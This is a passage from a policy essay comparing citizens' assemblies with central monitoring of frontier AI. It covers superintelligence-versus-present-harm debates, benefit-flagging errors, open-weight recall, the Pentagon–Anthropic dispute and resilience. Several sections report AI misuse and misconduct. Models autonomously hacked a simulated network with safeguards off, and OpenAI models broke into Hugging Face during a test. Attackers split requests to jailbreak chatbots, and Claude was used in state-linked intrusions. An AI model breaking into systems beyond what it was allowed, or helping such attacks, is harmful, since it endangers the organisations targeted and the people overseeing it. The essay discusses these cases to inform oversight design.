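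His point about existing institutions applies most strongly to national law. Voters can remove legislators who make bad AI policy, but not people whom a lottery picked for a few weekends, so an assembly would be a poor replacement for an elected parliament. It can still give parliament useful advice on a subject that politicians avoid. Ireland asked 99 citizens to consider its near-total ban on abortion, and in 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion for any reason. Parliament then called a referendum, in which 66% voted to remove the ban from the constitution. But in 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments that had grown out of another assembly, after the government changed the assembly's proposed wording.

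The objection is weaker for decisions inside companies. Someone has to choose the principles behind a chatbot's answers about religion, but few people would want parliament to write those answers. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies can also act faster than legislators, and that no single government has authority over a technology that crosses borders.

Critics doubt that ordinary people are competent to decide AI policy. In 2019 the America in One Room experiment brought 523 American voters to Dallas to discuss national policy for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. This shows that people do reconsider their views, though not that their new views are better. Members of an assembly on AI can sensibly judge how much risk to accept in order to cure a disease sooner, but they need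 specialists to tell them how large the risk is.

The organisers of a citizens' assembly have considerable power because they choose the question, the witnesses and often the voting rule. For example, a company that asks how its new model should behave has already decided to build it. An independent organiser, experts with opposing views and a right for members to call their own witnesses would reduce the risk that organisers steer the result. Members should also be able to say that the company asked the wrong question.

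Participation takes time that poorer people can least afford, which is part of Himmelreich's concern about resources. Payment and childcare help, but they add to the cost. Small minorities may also be missing altogether. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that a random assembly of 100 contains none of its members is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Organisers can reserve places for minority groups, and Bachmann and colleagues discuss rules that would give a group making up 10% of the stakeholders influence over at least 10% of the decisions. Neither measure guarantees that the majority will treat a minority fairly, so people still need individual rights that an assembly cannot vote away.

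The slowness of citizens' assemblies is a bigger problem in AI than in most fields. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, long enough for a frontier developer to release several models. Taiwan moved much faster, but on a narrow question. An assembly cannot approve every model, but it could set general limits once a year and leave officials to apply them.

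The French convention also shows the problem with a vague promise from a sponsor. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit them "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation, but he rejected three almost immediately, and his government weakened others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which advocates assemblies for AI, claims that more than 60% of the proposals are now in policy. In 2021, however, the members rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. Part of the difference is whether a weakened proposal counts as a success.

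*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part without giving them real power. A company can guard against this charge by saying in advance which kinds of recommendation it will adopt automatically, and by giving public reasons for each one it refuses. OpenAI gave some such reasons in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all held public consultations, but none of them said in advance which kinds of recommendation it would adopt automatically, and none asked people to decide how fast the companies should build more capable models.

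## How the two approaches compare on five cases

Many campaigners who want the public to have more say over AI object to the purpose of central monitoring as well as to who controls it. They think governments worry too much about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and too little about software that already stops people's benefits and ranks workers. If they are right, even an honest and competent monitor of frontier models would spend public money on the wrong problem.

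### Does superintelligence distract from present harm?

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (cited in *Big bang, low bar*). In 2024 Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* made a similar case on human rights grounds, arguing that the debate left out migrants, disabled people and others whom AI systems were most likely to harm. Müller and Spielkamp make the case most carefully in AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that long-term risks are real but think that superintelligence gets far too much attention. They and O'Sullivan make an argument in four steps.

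Technology executives talk as if superintelligence is certain to arrive, so governments ask how to make it safe and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. O'Sullivan notes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That timeline is short enough to justify investment now but too long for anyone to be held to account for the prediction.

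Then comes some arithmetic. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect, including people not yet born. On this method, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 trillion future people is worth:

10^13 ÷ 10^6 = 10^7, or 10 million lives

That would outweigh almost any present concern. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probability is only a guess, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and that a large enough number should not override a living person's rights. They also think the method neglects slower routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that could weaken democracies until they were unable to cooperate against any serious threat.

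Money and talent then follow the calculation. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, directed to AI safety research. O'Sullivan contrasts the prestige of that field with the treatment of content moderators, who view violent material for low pay so that AI systems can learn to filter it.

The last step is that companies that warn of catastrophe can benefit by presenting themselves as the only ones able to prevent it. Müller and Spielkamp add that the companies lose nothing by warning, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter.

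Parts of this argument don't apply to central monitoring. A government that can stop a training run is treating superintelligence as a choice. The case for monitoring also doesn't depend on trillions of future people, since the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. The claim that warnings are free is weaker since June 2026, when the US government took two Anthropic models off the market, which cost Anthropic money. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. The claim that attention shifts away from present harms matters more, and researchers can test at least part of it.

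### Three experiments on extinction warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style, so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

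The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read.

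One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% standard that many tests would produce several false positives even if the headlines had no effect at all:

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

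This is good evidence that a frightening article does not make readers stop caring about biased software, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, whereas O'Sullivan's complaint concerns years of grants, conferences and ministers' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

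The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026, while the EU's rules for high-risk uses such as credit and public benefits were delayed to December 2027. O'Sullivan would predict this, but late technical standards and business lobbying explain the delay at least as well as any preoccupation with superintelligence.

### A hardened network in 15 hours

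In December 2025, O'Sullivan described the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute as centred on extreme, hypothetical risks. Within a year, some of what the institute tests for had become real.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a strongly secured simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network had no deliberately planted way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

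The attack was also cheap. The newer model's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

A criminal would find a real company harder to hack than this test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss AI-enabled attacks as only a future threat.

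Some critics accept the danger but dislike the talk of rogue machines. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh blames people for the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that would have detected the intrusion, and somebody had left login details in a public dataset. This is a useful correction, but it strengthens the case for monitoring, because if careless testing caused the break-in, outsiders should be able to inspect the testing.

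The two approaches differ enough on more ordinary problems that the choice between them doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, which remains a much more speculative worry than hacking. The important questions in each of the five cases below are what information is needed, who holds it, who can act on it and how fast, and who can correct their mistakes.

### A wrongly flagged claimant

A parent loses her Child Benefit because a database match suggests that she has emigrated. She can prove she hasn't with a school letter or a doctor's appointment, while the agency knows why it flagged her and how often such flags are wrong. Each needs the other's information to fix the problem well.

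Monitoring frontier models would not help her. Matching two databases takes very little computation, so no compute threshold would cover it. Even if a benefits office used a frontier model, testing whether the model could break into a network would not show whether it picked out too many claimants from one ethnic group.

An official can restore her payments within days, and a tribunal can order it if he refuses. Changing the whole scheme takes longer and needs someone who can see thousands of files, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee. HMRC began repairs within weeks, but Robodebt lasted more than four years.

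Speed can also be the cause of the harm. Suppose an agency suspends 10,000 payments of £100 a month and takes a month to check them, and 38% of the claimants turn out to be ineligible. If it had kept paying everyone during the checks, it would have overpaid:

3,800 × £100 = £380,000

Stopping the money first withholds £620,000 from 6,200 families who are entitled to it. The agency can try to recover an overpayment later, but a family whose payment stops may be unable to pay this month's rent. A duty to give notice before stopping a payment would prevent most of that harm, and it requires no knowledge of AI.

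### A chatbot user planning an attack

Someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's computers, splitting the work into many innocent-looking requests. The company that runs the chatbot has the relevant information and can refuse the requests or close the account. The police can do more, but usually only after the company tells them.

Refusals have improved. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can keep trying, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is:

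1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

The company therefore has to notice the repeated attempts. OpenAI now watches accounts it considers high-risk across several conversations, so it has to keep some of those conversations for longer than a strict deletion rule would allow.

It also has to be quick. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. After the first signs, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them. At the speed GPT-6.2 Astra reached in the British test, one copy of a model could complete 15 such break-ins in a row in that time.

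Community governance and citizens' assemblies are far too slow to stop this user, but they could help decide beforehand what the company should watch for. A central authority doesn't need to read the chats either, because it can have testers pose as attackers, measure how many get through, and then require the company to improve.

Mistaken account closures are likely to affect security researchers and novelists, whose questions resemble an attacker's. At present, the company that closed the account usually decides the appeal. A right to notice, reasons and a human review would suit these users as well as it suits someone refused a loan, with an exception where notice would warn a real attacker.

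### A dangerous model that anyone can download

Researchers discover that an open-weight model, after further training, can do something far more dangerous than its developer realised. Anyone with the hardware can check their finding, but nobody has a complete list of who holds copies.

The developer can remove the official download, and sites that host models can take down the copies they find. They have very little time. At one gigabit a second, the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights take:

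(1.56 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^9 = 12,480 seconds, or about 3.5 hours

Under FRONTIER, a verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. In that time, a single connection could send out 20 complete copies.

Central monitoring could still partly recall a model this large. Most people who run it rent chips from cloud companies, and a government could order those companies to stop serving it. That would inconvenience many honest users and would not stop a hostile state or a criminal with his own hardware. Central monitoring would do almost nothing to recall a small model that runs on a laptop.

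Once copies of a model have spread, the people who run the systems under threat are best placed to act. If the model is a hacking tool, they can use it to rehearse the attack while they repair their software. They may have no comparable defence ready for a biological danger.

If the researchers were wrong, the developer can restore the download and apologise to its users, but a mistaken release is permanent. A decision is therefore useful only if it comes before publication.

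### Control turned against critics and rivals

Central monitoring gives someone the power to restrict AI companies, and that person may use it against a company they dislike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can pressure a developer even without a monitoring law.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

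The courts moved much more slowly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September, 206 days after Hegseth's declaration. The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products had passed on 2 September, so a victory for the company would have come after it.

Hegseth had also declared Claude a risk under a different law, and a federal judge in San Francisco found that designation unlawful in August (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C.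 Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon can reasonably reply that it was acting as a customer, and a customer may refuse a product whose maker limits its use. The exclusion covered the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it, and left everyone else free to use Claude. It is also uncomfortable for a private company to decide what an elected government may do in a war. Congress could legislate on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which would be better than leaving either question to Hegseth or Anthropic.

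But an order issued so soon after a refusal would make any supplier hesitate to refuse. An official with licensing power could do more damage, because he could keep a model from all its users. Outsiders can only infer the signer's real reasons for such an order from documents that a court or legislature forces him to release.

Companies can punish rivals in the same way. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the programming tools company. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. No public authority was involved, and Windsurf had no obvious place to appeal.

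The democratic proposals are strongest in this case. Open weights already offer some protection from this kind of pressure, and a public computing service with published rules would give smaller companies another supplier. Both may fall short of the best closed models, but a supplier has much more difficulty pressuring customers who have a tolerable alternative.

### Two countries racing

The United States and China each say they would slow down if the other did. Each needs to know whether the other is secretly training a more capable model, and the other's government and companies hold that information. Only the two governments, acting together, can arrange for inspectors to count chips and check data centres.

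Individual rights, deletion rules and local algorithm registers do almost nothing to solve this problem. O'Sullivan would object to describing it as an arms race, because such talk makes caution look unpatriotic and shuts down debate. The warning is fair, but it doesn't help a government that suspects, perhaps correctly, that its rival is pressing ahead. A citizens' assembly could advise on the terms of an agreement but could not verify compliance.

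In arms control, detecting a violation is sometimes easier than resolving the dispute that follows. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government denied the breach for years before admitting it in 1989. Leads in AI are measured in months, so a dispute that long would make an agreement worthless.

Inspectors can also accuse a country that has kept its promise. Suppose monthly checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one is:

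1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

A government that resumed racing at the first alarm would probably wreck a sound agreement within two years. The two countries would therefore need a joint commission that could examine an alarm quickly, send inspectors back and settle the matter before either side retaliated. The commission would have to be small, expert and partly secret, and therefore highly technocratic.

### The cases side by side

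| Case | Information needed and who holds it | Who can act | How fast | Who can correct a mistake | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged claimant | Her circumstances (she does); error rates (the agency does) | Officials, tribunals, auditors | Days for one file, often years for a scheme | Tribunal, court or legislature | Individual rights and public oversight |
| Chatbot user planning an attack | The pattern of requests (the company) | The company, then the police | A break-in may take hours, an investigation days | Usually only the company | Company monitoring that outsiders test |
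| Dangerous downloadable model | What it can do (anyone can test); where copies are (nobody fully knows) | Host sites, cloud companies, defenders | Copies spread within hours | Nobody, if the release was the mistake | Tests before release, repairs afterwards |
| Control turned on critics or rivals | The real reason for the restriction (whoever imposed it) | Courts, legislatures, other suppliers | Ten days to order Claude's removal, 206 for a ruling | A higher court or the legislature | Legal limits and independent alternatives |
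| Two countries racing | Whether the rival has slowed (the rival) | Both governments together | Leads last months, disputes can last years | A joint commission, if they create one | Mutual inspection |

### Resilience or restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely much less on restricting access to powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm, including harm nobody has predicted.

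They start from the limits of what a model can detect. A fraudulent email may contain the same words as an honest one from a bank, so a model often cannot distinguish a criminal's request from a legitimate one. The email does its damage only if it passes the spam filter, the recipient clicks the link and the fake site collects their password. Email providers, browser makers and banks can each interrupt that sequence, whichever model wrote the message.

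Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions can last. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a given capability, and governments have to monitor more of them. Meanwhile, a few companies hold the restricted models, so one theft or failure affects everybody, and fewer independent researchers learn how to defend against them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that are useful however AI develops, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences.

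Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. Restricting open weights gained months at best, and the Anthropic dispute showed how a government's executive branch can use its leverage over a developer. *Cyber chief*, a statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Cheap attacks can also help defenders. A hospital could run a capable model against its own network for a few hundred dollars to find weaknesses, though repairing them would cost far more.

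The British test also gives reason to worry about relying on resilience alone. The simulated company had followed much of the standard advice and still lost every time. A security team on duty might have caught the intruder, but many schools and small hospitals don't have one. After the results came out, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risks for all organisations. Most of them will need years to respond.

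Some harms do not leave years. Suppose someone releases an engineered virus and infections double every three days. An international effort aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which would be remarkably fast. After 99 days of unchecked growth, a single infection would have become:

2^33 ≈ 8.6 billion

That is more than the population of the world. No real epidemic grows so smoothly, because people stay at home and survivors become immune, but the calculation shows why a society can't simply wait and adapt. It can prepare by improving ventilation, stockpiling masks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Until those defences exist, withholding the most dangerous help for even a few months has some value.

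The two approaches therefore disagree less than they seem to. Resilience is the better main policy for fraud and most hacking, where people can recover and learn. Restriction is easiest to justify when a single failure could leave no chance to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a restriction alone will eventually fail, so a government that imposes one should use the time it gains to build defences.

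### A combined design

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer a theory for combining the approaches. They treat the most capable AI systems as a fourth holder of power in society, alongside the public, the state and companies, and want each to check the others. They argue that individual rights treat harms as separate violations and so miss how AI can concentrate power or change public debate as a whole. They also criticise regulation that applies only once a product reaches the market, after its designers have made the choices that matter. Readers can accept both criticisms without regarding software as a member of society.

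In a practical version, a statute would limit the monitor to the largest developers and data centres. The monitor could inspect models and security but would have no right to collect customers' conversations. Existing courts, auditors and regulators would continue to oversee benefits offices, employers and banks, because expertise in cyberattacks is no particular help in reviewing a refused loan.

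The monitor would also have to justify itself quickly and repeatedly. Under FRONTIER's 45-day limit on provisional orders, the Pentagon's order of 6 March would have expired on 20 April, five months before the court ruled, unless Hegseth had given new reasons. Separating regulation from buying would also help, so that a department in a dispute with a supplier could not decide whether other people may use the supplier's products.

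Courts are a weaker check when they hear only one side in secret. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance granted nearly 34,000 warrants and refused 11. These figures overstate its compliance, because judges sometimes had the government change an application before they approved it. Still, a court reviewing AI restrictions should hear from the developer or, where secrecy prevents that, from an independent lawyer with security clearance who argues against the government.

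Deletion rules would apply to the monitor as well as to companies. The monitor could keep its test results and the reasons for each order, which courts and historians will need. It could delete raw logs and personal data after a short fixed period, which would leave a future government with much less data to misuse.

Public reports would let voters judge whether the monitor deserved its powers. They should cover how many developers it inspected, how many releases it delayed and how often a court overruled it. The AI Security Institute's report on its network tests is a reasonable model for the technical side. It named the models that broke in and stated that their safeguards were off. Results like these can be published without giving attackers instructions.

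### Conflicts that remain

Under any design, an emergency order takes effect before the company it restricts can get a full hearing, so someone has to bear the loss if the order is a mistake. A law could shift part of that loss to the state by making it compensate developers whose models it blocked without good reason, but officials worried about the expense might then hesitate to act on a real danger.

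Secrecy causes a similar difficulty. Explaining exactly why a model is dangerous helps attackers, but without that explanation outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor is protecting the public or a favoured company. A legislative committee with access to the secret evidence partly solves this if it includes opposition members.

An open source community that needs approval before publishing a frontier model is no longer free to publish it. Few projects would need approval today, but the conflict will return whenever one catches up with the frontier. Deletion rules will also continue to destroy some evidence that investigators later want.

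The hardest conflict concerns the state's own AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Pentagon wanted Claude for every lawful use. A monitor within the executive is unlikely to restrain the executive's own army or intelligence services. A legislature could give an independent inspector access to these services, but only over the objections of those who hold the secrets, and rival countries would watch for signs that inspection had weakened the services.
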